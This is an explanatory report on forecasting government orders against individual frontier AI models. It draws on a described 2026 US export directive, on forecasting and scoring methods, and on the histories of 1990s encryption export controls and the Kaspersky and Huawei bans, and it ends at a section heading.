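# Forecasting when a government will act against a specific frontier AI model

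## What counts as a state order against one AI model, and how such events are forecast

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led the American company Anthropic to take two commercial AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for all users. The Associated Press called this the most significant US step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI models, in a report carried by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

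Frontier models are AI models at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. A small number of companies build them. Most of these models stay on servers that the company controls, and customers reach them over the internet through a chat application or an interface that lets their own software send requests (an API). Making a model available in this way, to the public or to a chosen group, is called deployment. A government that wants to end a deployment therefore needs only one company to act, and the company can comply within hours. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as files that anyone can copy, and a government order cannot recall those copies.

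A model-specific order is a binding government act that restricts access to or sale of one named AI model or product. General AI regulation instead sets rules for a whole class of models or developers. For example, the US "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 extended export controls to model weights in general, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, as Just Security recounts in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

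Chip controls can slow a developer's next model but leave its existing ones online. They are easy to confuse with model-specific orders because the legal paperwork can be identical. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent chip exporters "is-informed" letters, which privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence for a given item. The June 2026 letter was also an is-informed letter, so a count of such letters would be a very poor measure of how often governments act against models.

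Companies also withhold models on their own. Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos, out of concern about its use in cyberattacks, before the Commerce Department sent its letter. To outsiders, a model withheld by its company looks much like one restricted by the state, and the difference is even less clear when a company decides to wait after a call from officials.

### The forms of action

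Governments have several ways of acting against a single product. From the weakest in law to the strongest, they are:

1. Informal request: officials ask a company to delay or limit a model, and the company may refuse.
2. Exclusion from government purchasing: public agencies, and sometimes their contractors, may no longer buy the product.
3. Licence requirement: the company needs a government licence before it gives some or all users access.
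4. Network or app-store block: a regulator makes internet providers, app stores or the company itself cut off users in one country.
5. Forced sale or ban by statute: a legislature outlaws the product, or outlaws it unless its owner sells.

An informal request is not an order because it does not bind the company, but it can still change who gets a model. On 26 June 2026 another American developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Purchasing bans are binding but hard to classify. Earlier in 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence or federal contracts on security grounds. This designation names a company, not a model, so whether it counts depends on the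 question's wording.

The list is in order of legal force, not practical effect. A licence requirement can have a wider effect than a national block. The June letter required a licence only for access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its American users at short notice, so it switched the models off worldwide. The forms also differ in how much warning they give. A statute passes through committees and votes in public, whereas an is-informed letter can arrive without notice, as this one did on a Friday afternoon.

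### Trigger, cause, stated reason and instrument

Suppose that a country's privacy regulator blocks an imaginary chatbot called Heron. On Monday a newspaper reports that Heron showed some users other people's conversations, and on Thursday the regulator orders the block. The newspaper report is the trigger, the event after which officials acted. Ministers have also complained for a year that the company stores citizens' data abroad, and an election is close, so the underlying cause may be older than the report. In its press release, the regulator instead says it acted because Heron does not check its users' ages. The legal instrument is an emergency clause in the data-protection statute, which lets the regulator act before hearing from the company.

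The cause of an order affects whether a government will act at all in the next year or two, while the trigger mostly affects which week it acts. The stated reason is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials tend to give the reason that their instrument allows. A privacy regulator, for example, will cite a privacy fault. The instrument determines how fast the order can come, whether a court can suspend it and what the company must do to have it lifted.

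Naming a trigger also means inferring a cause from timing, and the inference can be wrong. Heron's leak, for example, may have been the third that year, with no government action after the other two. In real cases, too, there is often little evidence. When Just Security published its analysis of the June 2026 letter, the US government had not published the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis.

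### How a forecast question works

Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast public events, compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. These criteria are the written rules that decide whether the question ends as yes or no, and they include the deadline. "Will the government act against Heron?" cannot be scored until it has a deadline, and a 10% chance of action by the end of the month means something different from a 10% chance by the end of the decade. The probability should normally fall as weeks pass without an event, even if there is no other news.

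Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria had come true. "Will the United States ban an AI model?" fails because it doesn't specify whether a ban includes an order that covers only foreigners but is followed by the company withdrawing the model for everybody, an order that nobody outside the company and the government has seen, or an order that officials lift before the deadline. All of this happened with the June letter, which took effect on 12 June and ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). A question about whether such an order would be issued by 1 July would have resolved yes, but one about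 whether it would be in force on that day would have resolved no.

Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. It does not score either kind. If a government sends a company a private letter and the company keeps quiet, a question about the letter will probably resolve as no, so resolved questions are likely to undercount less visible government actions.

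Metaculus's main forecast is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In the platform's own example, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins with a forecast of 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws. One extreme forecast moves the median little in a large group but can move it a lot when there are only three forecasters, so the number of forecasters matters when interpreting a community prediction.

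Another way to get a forecast is from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, each contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys many contracts at 25 cents breaks even only if the events happen a quarter of the time, so traders and journalists read that price as a 25% chance. Polymarket, a larger and more loosely regulated rival, works the same way with a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Manifold uses play money that can't be exchanged for cash. Its *FAQ* argues that its traders compete for prestige and that play-money markets still have forecasting power.

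How far can one trust the price? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, showed that under a broad range of assumptions it lies close to the average belief of the traders. That leaves open whether the traders are right. The test for this is calibration: of all the contracts that trade at 70 cents, about 70% should pay out. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket by fitting the equation

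logit(P) = a + b · logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Here p is the price and P is how often contracts at that price paid out. If a is near zero and b is 1, prices are right on average. A b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before they closed, Le found a b of 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to about an 83% chance.

Contracts on orders against AI models usually trade at low prices, where the same distortion makes unlikely events look likelier than they are. Applying Le's slope for Kalshi to a price of 8 cents gives a chance of about 1%. Le's average slope of 1.45 for politics on Polymarket gives about 3%. Both figures are rough because they leave out the intercept a, and because Le's political category covers elections and policy of every kind.

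Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, suggest a smaller correction. Across 588 million Polymarket trades, buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, which would turn a price of 8 cents into a chance of 6 or 7%. But the uncertainty range around that estimate includes zero, and when the two economists grouped related contracts by event and weighted every event equally, the same purchases earned about 4%. In politics, buyers of unlikely outcomes lost money under both of the main methods.

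The losses were no smaller in events where Polymarket lets sellers share collateral across outcomes and so put up less cash. This suggests that the losses aren't explained by the cash needed to bet against a long shot, where a trader has to tie up 92 cents to earn 8. A price of a few cents on a government action is probably too high, but nobody has established by how much.

### The Brier score

To find out who forecast well, one needs a score. The usual one is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

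Brier score = (p − o)²

The outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. His rule achieves this. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the score to expect is

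q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. The second term comes from uncertainty in the world, and honest forecasting can't remove it.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) adds up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice the modern figure. Anyone who compares published scores has to check which version was used. Brier's example has ten rain forecasts that score 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so somebody with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. Comparing a score with this baseline is more useful than looking at the score alone. The Metaculus community scored 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021, but we can't say how good that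 is without knowing how hard the questions were.

### Base rates and rare events

The "30% every time" in Brier's example is a base rate, meaning how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases or periods. The comparable cases are obvious for rain but not for orders against AI models. A forecaster in May 2026 who looked for US export controls on access to a named AI model would have found none, since Mayer Brown calls that step unprecedented. Including any regulator that had blocked a chatbot in its own country would have added several cases, and going back to the encryption software of the 1990s would have added more. Each choice gives a different rate, and an event with no past cases can still happen.

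The Brier score, where lower is better, gives little credit for skill at forecasting rare events. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and only 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with fifty questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125. This is worse than the average of about 0.1 for a forecaster who only knows the base rate for the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15. If the rare events are ones that shut down a product overnight, most people would find the first forecaster more useful.

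The Brier score can also favour false certainty. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, takes an event with a true chance of 10% and compares a forecast of 0% with one of 25%. The 0% forecast gets the better (lower) average score, 0.10 against 0.1125, even though it treats the event as impossible. Jewson would replace the Brier score with a measure based on the probability the forecast gave to what happened.

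Metaculus bases its scoring on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster gave an order a 2% chance and another gave it 10%, and the order came. Their Brier scores, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, are 0.96 and 0.81, both poor. Their log scores, where higher is better, are −3.9 and −2.3, a much wider gap in proportion. The drawback of the log score is that a single surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting no forecast below 0.1% or above 99.9%.

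A question about whether an order will come before a deadline can resolve as yes at any time but as no only at the end, so a forecaster could try to game the scoring by forecasting near 100% at first and lowering the forecast later. To prevent this, Metaculus averages scores over the question's whole planned life and counts every day after an early resolution as zero, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Someone who rightly expected an order that came in the first month of a year-long question will therefore receive only a small score for it.

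No scoring rule can make up for the shortage of cases. If the chance of an order is 10% a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 35%. If the chance of an order is 2% a year, it is about 82%. Ten years without an order are therefore only a little more than twice as likely under the lower figure, which is weak evidence for choosing between two forecasts that differ by a factor of five.

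## Export controls on encryption software, 1991 to 2000

At the start of the 1990s, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export under the same regulations as weapons. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Exporting it without a licence was a felony, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*. A State Department official justified the controls by saying that the spread of such products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital information from the United States, in a statement quoted by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

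The controls covered a whole class of software, but officials applied them one program at a time, by ruling that a given program needed a licence. Such a ruling closely resembles an order against one AI model.

### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In June 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail. The Senate was then considering a bill with a non-binding resolution in favour of "trap doors" that would let the government read encrypted messages. In the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written for a later court case, he said he wanted the public to have cryptography before it became illegal. Copies soon appeared abroad. Like published model weights, PGP could not be recalled once people had copied it.

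Customs agents did not visit Zimmermann until February 1993, twenty months after PGP's release, according to Reason's *Code Blues*. That September, prosecutors served a grand jury subpoena on ViaCrypt, which was about to sell a commercial version. In *PGP Customs investigation subpoena*, Zimmermann (1993) wrote that Customs attributed the escalation to a recent State Department ruling that PGP was not exportable. If so, the trigger was a decision inside the government, more than two years after the program came out. However, the account is second-hand and comes from the investigation's main target.

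On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charges and declined to say why. Zimmermann's defence lawyer, Dubois (1996), guessed at the reasons in *News Release*. Perhaps Zimmermann had broken no law, or perhaps the government feared that a judge would find that posting software on an American site is not an export, or would strike down the export law altogether. In a newspaper remark that McCullagh (1996) forwarded to a mailing list, the prosecutor, William Keane, warned people not to conclude that "the Internet is now free for export". A forecaster who saw a grand jury at work in 1993 might well have put the chance of an indictment above 50%, but no indictment followed.

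### The 40-bit limit

For ordinary software companies, the controls became a limit on key length in 1992. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had in effect stopped American companies from exporting products with cryptography in them. On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration reached a deal with the Software Publishers Association, which expected sales of encryption software to exceed $5 billion a year within five years, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). The State Department would approve programs that used either of two named algorithms with keys of about 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. Critics objected that such short keys would give a false sense of security, Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*.

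Netscape therefore made two versions of Navigator, an early web browser, with 128-bit keys for the United States and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 a French student broke the 40-bit version in eight days with 120 workstations and two supercomputers, as Sandberg (1995) reported in *French Hacker Cracks Netscape Code, Shrugging Off U.S. Encryption Scheme*. Breaking the 128-bit version by the same method would take 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long. Netscape said the attack could cost as much as $10,000 in computing, far too much for a credit-card thief. The next year another student broke the 40-bit version for $584 per session on specialised hardware, according to *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*.

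The limit also weakened encryption for Americans, though it was never meant to cover them. Netscape sold its strong version but could not offer it for download, because foreigners might download it too. Metzger (1995) estimated on a computer-security mailing list that 99% of the public used the weak export version, though this was a rough guess.

### Clipper and the move to the Commerce Department

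The government's own proposal for strong encryption was the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting telephone calls. The Clinton White House authorised the chip in April 1993 and made its method a federal standard in February 1994 (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005). Each call had its own session key, and the chip sent a copy of that key at the start of the call, encrypted under a second key known to the government. Someone with a lawful wiretap could therefore recover the session key and decrypt the call, however strong the cipher. Blaze describes this mechanism, which cryptographers call key escrow, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

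Matt Blaze, then at Bell Labs, did much to defeat the Clipper chip by finding an attack that would let a determined user get around the escrow. By July 1994 the administration was backing away from the proposal, according to MIT's *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, and it was dead by 1996. At the software industry's request, Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill in 1993 to loosen the export rules, but the House Intelligence Committee deleted it from a larger export bill after heavy lobbying by the NSA, according to *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*.

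On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The reasons, given in a memorandum in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), were that civilians were increasingly using encryption and that the market mattered to the US economy. Under the Commerce rule that followed in the Federal Register (1996), companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to building key recovery, a successor to escrow that would again give the authorities a way to get the keys. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that American products would still have to conform to export controls, which left international communications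 vulnerable.

### The cracking of DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys. US officials maintained that breaking one DES message would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000 from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips. The previous record, set on a network of tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days.

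EFF's machine tried 88 billion keys a second. It found the DES key in 56 hours, after trying about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ keys, a quarter of the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible. This was somewhat lucky, since the average search would take about four and a half days. At the same speed, the machine could try every possible 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Six months later, EFF and collaborators around the world found a DES key in under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

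Cryptographers had long expected such a machine. *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) called forecasts of its falling cost, some from the late 1970s, "dead-on", and said the news was how long the government had denied that anyone could build one. Experts therefore learned little from the demonstration, but it made the government's denial impossible to defend in public.

In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke DES, the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. Companies could now export them to nearly every country after a single technical review (FindLaw, *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*). The timing fits two explanations: EFF's machine forced the change, or the NSA had little to lose from DES exports once a small nonprofit could break the cipher. Either way, the demonstration led to looser rules because it showed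 that the encryption the government allowed was weak, not that the encryption it banned was dangerous. Forecasters need to ask which of these a new disclosure shows.

### The relaxation of January 2000

On 16 September 1999 the administration announced a much larger change, which took effect as an interim rule in January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to individuals, businesses and other non-government users, and could also export retail encryption products to foreign governments, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

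Some controls remained after 2000. In October 2000 the Commerce Department removed a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, but it did not extend mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits until June 2002. Forecasters would therefore have done better to ask whether a company could sell a 128-bit browser to a French customer without an individual licence, which would have had a clear answer, than whether the controls would end in 2000.

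### Publishing code as an export

For most of the decade, the government also claimed that people could export software by publishing it or showing it to someone. Under the Commerce Department's 1996 rules, exporting encryption software included posting it on an internet site that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took adequate precautions against foreign access. Showing software to a foreign national inside the United States also counted, which lawyers call a deemed export. The June 2026 letter about Anthropic's models likewise restricted access by foreign nationals.

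Printed source code was exempt from the controls. In 1995 MIT Press published the whole source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. It had asked the State Department whether the book needed a licence and got no reply. Zimmermann heard that this was because the agencies involved could not agree. When another applicant asked to export source code on a floppy disk, officials classed the disk as a defence article, even though they had cleared essentially the same code in a printed book. EFF published the design of its DES-cracking machine only on paper because of the exemption.

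Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, took the theory to court. He had written a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the rules were absurd. They controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common kind of scrambling routine, and Snuffle turned any such function into encryption. When Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, officials said yes, even for the academic paper describing the method. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in February 1995.

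Federal district judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She later found the State Department's rules unconstitutional, and then the Commerce Department's, but suspended the injunction while the government appealed. On 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one. It found that the licensing scheme applied directly to scientific expression and gave officials boundless discretion without proper safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review the refusal. The 90-day limit on decisions also lapsed if officials referred an application to the President. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that source code is mainly a tool for making a computer encrypt messages, and that exporting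 it is closer to conduct than to speech. The majority took no position on object code, the form that a computer runs.

The full court withdrew the opinion on 30 September 1999, less than five months after it was issued, and agreed to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The January 2000 rule then changed the regulations in dispute, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel without deciding it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but Patel ruled in 2003 that Bernstein had no standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

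Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained the appeal ruling that remained in force. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about five programs, and three weeks later he learned that four of them were subject to export controls. On 4 April 2000 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. It too sent the case back because of the new export rule. No appeal ruling that struck down the encryption controls remained in force, although people often cite these cases as proof that the courts struck them down.

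### Which pressures ended the controls

The US government announced relaxations of the controls in July 1992, November 1996, September 1998 and September 1999. Three changes in the seven years after the first would suggest about a one-in-three chance of a relaxation in any given year. But that average hides the quickening pace, as the gaps between announcements shrank from 52 months to 22 and then to 12. The estimate also depends on hindsight, because a forecaster in 1995 had only one relaxation to count.

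The executive branch made all of these changes. A question on whether Congress would loosen the controls, or whether an appeal court would finally strike them down, should have resolved no, but one on whether officials would loosen them would have resolved yes three more times. Congress and the courts still mattered as threats. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists them among four explanations for the end of key escrow, along with advances in public cryptography and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It also cites the view that the White House knew Congress would kill the Clipper chip if the administration did not withdraw it.

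The courts' influence is hard to separate from that of business. In November 1996 the government moved encryption to the Commerce Department a few weeks before Patel ruled against the State Department's rules, and the announcement of September 1999 came four months after the panel's decision. Both times, the government changed the rules under challenge before a higher court could settle the matter. But software companies had been pressing the White House since long before either ruling, and their complaint grew stronger every year. By a count that EFF cited, 281 foreign products and 466 American ones used DES by December 1997, so a foreign customer who could not buy American encryption could buy it elsewhere. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) gave this as the industry's main argument. Foreign supply made the controls both costly to American companies and less useful to the NSA, so it is the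 best single indicator to watch.

### Whether the controls failed or bought time

People who think the controls failed can point to PGP, which by 1996 was the world's de facto standard for encrypted e-mail, even though its author had spent three years under criminal investigation. The think tank New America writes in *With Encryption Once Again under threat, OTI explores history* that by the end of the 1990s policymakers had come to endorse strong encryption for the sake of the economy, internet security and civil liberties. The controls also did harm at home. Americans used browsers with weak encryption, and some cryptographers censored themselves for fear of hurting a future licence application.

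The case that export controls delayed the use of strong encryption is that most people never install special software, and for years their existing browsers used 40-bit keys. In 1995 a key that short could deter a thief, but an intelligence agency with large computers could break it. Commerce moved onto the internet during the seven and a half years between the 40-bit deal and the rule that let companies export strong encryption freely. How much the NSA read because of this is secret, so nobody outside government can say whether the delay was worthwhile.

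The controls seem to have delayed strong encryption for ordinary users of mass-market products, but hardly at all for anyone who went looking for PGP, including the terrorists and drug smugglers whom officials named as a reason for the controls. An official who wants to slow a technology's spread, and doesn't expect to stop it, can still see the 1990s as a partial success. The existence of foreign or freely copied alternatives is therefore a better guide to how long a control will last than to whether a government will impose one.

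## The bans on Kaspersky and Huawei

The encryption controls of the 1990s limited what American companies could sell abroad. Two decades later, the US government restricted foreign products at home, namely antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky Lab and network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In both cases it first stopped its own agencies from buying the products and only later restricted other customers or suppliers. The Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was the same kind of purchasing exclusion, so forecasters should know how these exclusions grow and how fast.

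### Warnings about Kaspersky, 2004 to 2017

Antivirus software has to read a computer's files to find the dangerous ones. It runs with very broad privileges and sends reports to its maker, so anyone who controls it can search the machine. By 2017 some 400 million people used Kaspersky's product, including officials at about two dozen US agencies, according to a New York Times report that the Anchorage Daily News carried as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017).

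Military intelligence had doubts much earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency began describing Kaspersky as a "threat actor" in 2004, and the Pentagon issued a department-wide threat assessment in 2012, according to The Hill's *Pentagon flagged Kaspersky as potential threat in 2004*. At some point the Pentagon stopped using the software because of intelligence it had received. Essye Miller, one of its security officials, could not tell a House hearing in November 2017 which year that was, and she knew of no warning to other agencies (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018).

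Civilian agencies meanwhile kept acquiring Kaspersky's software, often without noticing. Jeanette Manfra, who ran cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, said at the same hearing that civilian purchasing rules were based mainly on price and that most copies had probably come bundled with other purchases. In March 2016 the Washington Free Beacon's *DIA* (2016) described another military notice, which warned that Russian hackers could use the software to get into the control systems of American utilities.

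The strongest evidence came from Israeli intelligence officers, who broke into Kaspersky's network in 2014 and found Russian government hackers using the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of US intelligence programmes. The Israelis gave the NSA screenshots. The hackers had taken classified documents from an NSA employee who had improperly kept them on a home computer with Kaspersky installed. This account comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and it does not establish whether anyone at Kaspersky knew. The company denied any involvement.

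### The directive and the statute

Kaspersky came up in at least five congressional committee hearings between March and July 2017, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2018). At one of them, Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would put the company's software on their own computers, and all six said no. On 11 July the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing contracts for the whole government, removed Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors, but copies that agencies had already installed stayed in place (Center for Internet Security, *Cyber Alert*, 2017).

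On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products. The order, *BOD 17-01*, was a binding operational directive, which is a compulsory instruction to federal agencies on information security. Agencies had 30 days to find and report the products and 60 days to write a removal plan. At 90 days they had to start removing the products, unless the department decided otherwise because of new information. The department's notice gave Kaspersky until 3 November to reply (Department of Homeland Security, 2017), and the company later got another week.

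The directive exempted national security systems and some military and intelligence systems, and it did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15% of those, or roughly 14 agencies, had found Kaspersky software. Manfra said the department had no conclusive evidence that the software had led to any breach. According to the Times report, however, the directive was based largely on what Israel had found three years earlier.

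Congress was already writing a broader ban. In July 2017 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed one for the Defense Department alone, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen then introduced an amendment covering every federal agency. The House passed the final defence bill on 14 November, the same day as the hearing, and the Senate passed it two days later. From 1 October 2018, Section 1634 barred the whole federal government from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". That wording closed the gap for Kaspersky code embedded in other products, and the statute had no exemption for national security systems.

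### Why Kaspersky lost in court

The company sued over both measures. It argued mainly that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. Kaspersky Lab pointed out in its complaint that it had no criminal conviction, and that officials had admitted to Congress that they had no conclusive evidence of a breach.

A law is a bill of attainder if it singles somebody out and punishes them. The government conceded the first point, so the case depended on whether the law was a punishment. Courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments such as banishment, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. The second question usually matters most.

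On 30 November 2018 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on all three. It found that protecting federal computers was a legitimate purpose and that removing a risky product was an ordinary way to do it. Kaspersky had suggested milder options, such as an expiry date for the ban or a condition that the company leave Russia, and had said Congress could have left the matter to debarment, the normal procedure for excluding contractors. The judges answered that debarment only blocks future contracts, so the software would have stayed on federal machines. They called the law "prophylactic, not punitive" and compared it to a customer taking its business elsewhere.

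Kaspersky's separate suit against the directive failed for a different reason. The statute banned everything the directive banned and more, so striking down the directive would not have helped the company, and the court therefore had no jurisdiction. By passing the statute, Congress had in effect protected the directive from court review.

Two limits of the ruling matter for later cases. The court did not decide whether the allegations against Kaspersky were true, and used the hearing records only to show what Congress had heard. It also stressed that private customers remained free to buy the product. A statute that stopped all sales would impose a heavier burden, and the government could not defend it as its own choice as a customer.

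### The invasion of Ukraine and the sales ban

For more than four years after the directive, American homes and businesses could still buy Kaspersky software, partly for legal reasons. Regulatory powers other than a May 2019 executive order stopped short of blocking private use of the software, Reuters reported in *Ukraine war causes US to step up security probe of software maker* (2022), published by The National. President Trump's order let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control of a "foreign adversary".

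The Justice Department asked Commerce to use this power against Kaspersky on 25 August 2021, six months before Russia invaded Ukraine, but little happened until the White House pressed for progress in March 2022. Officials had begun classified briefings to warn some American companies about the software the day after the invasion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-U.S. warned firms about Russia's Kaspersky software day after invasion* (2022). On 25 March the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, added Kaspersky to its list of products that threaten national security. Recipients of federal subsidies could no longer spend them on Kaspersky, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kaspersky Named First Russian Company on Security Risk List* (2022).

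The FCC (2022) announcement did not mention Ukraine, and it also added two Chinese telecoms companies. In a statement that Commsrisk reprinted, Kaspersky complained that the decision was political and not based on a technical assessment. Germany's cybersecurity agency only advised customers to switch to other suppliers that month, according to TechRadar's *Kaspersky facing further US probe as Russian war rages on*.

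The Commerce case still took more than two years. The department issued a subpoena in May 2022, sent Kaspersky its provisional findings in October 2023, received a written defence in January 2024 and signed the ban on 14 June 2024. The dates are from the *Final Determination* (2024) of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office. The ban stopped Kaspersky's new sales in the United States from 20 July. From 29 September it also stopped updates to existing customers and resale of the software.

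The ban worked mainly by cutting off updates. People who kept the software faced no penalty, but antivirus software that cannot recognise new viruses soon loses its value. The ban did not cover purely informational services, such as security training and threat reports. It was the first that Commerce had issued under the 2019 powers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024).

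The invasion is the clearest trigger in the Kaspersky case, but it prompted work on an investigation that was already open. The sales ban came more than a year after the invasion, so a forecaster would have been wrong to give it a high chance within the first year or to dismiss it after that.

### Huawei: the 2012 report and the purchasing ban

American security officials had obstructed Huawei's attempts to buy into US technology companies since 2008, when its bid with a private equity firm for the network company 3Com collapsed. The House Intelligence Committee issued the first detailed public warning on 8 October 2012. After investigating for about a year, it concluded that Huawei and a smaller Chinese rival, ZTE, had not cooperated fully and that the Chinese state could use their equipment for spying or sabotage. In nonbinding recommendations, it urged the government to keep both companies'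 equipment out of sensitive systems and private network operators to find other suppliers.

Congress wrote the recommendation into law in stages. The defence act of December 2017, which banned Kaspersky from federal systems, also barred Huawei equipment from the Pentagon's nuclear and missile-defence communications. Section 889 of the next year's act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, imposed the general purchasing ban. From August 2019 federal agencies could not buy equipment from Huawei, ZTE or three other Chinese companies. From August 2020 they could not sign contracts with any company that used such equipment as a substantial part of its systems, even in work unrelated to the government.

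That second stage went further than the Kaspersky statute. A contractor with one federal customer and a thousand private ones had to remove Huawei equipment from its own network or give up the federal customer.

Huawei sued in a Texas federal court in March 2019, arguing, as Kaspersky had, that the law was a bill of attainder. Judge Amos Mazzant ruled for the government in February 2020. He reasoned, much as the D.C. Circuit had, that Congress had restricted how the government spends its money and that Huawei could still sell to everyone else. In June 2021, an appeals court also rejected Huawei's challenge to the FCC's limits on subsidies.

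### The Entity List and the licences that softened it

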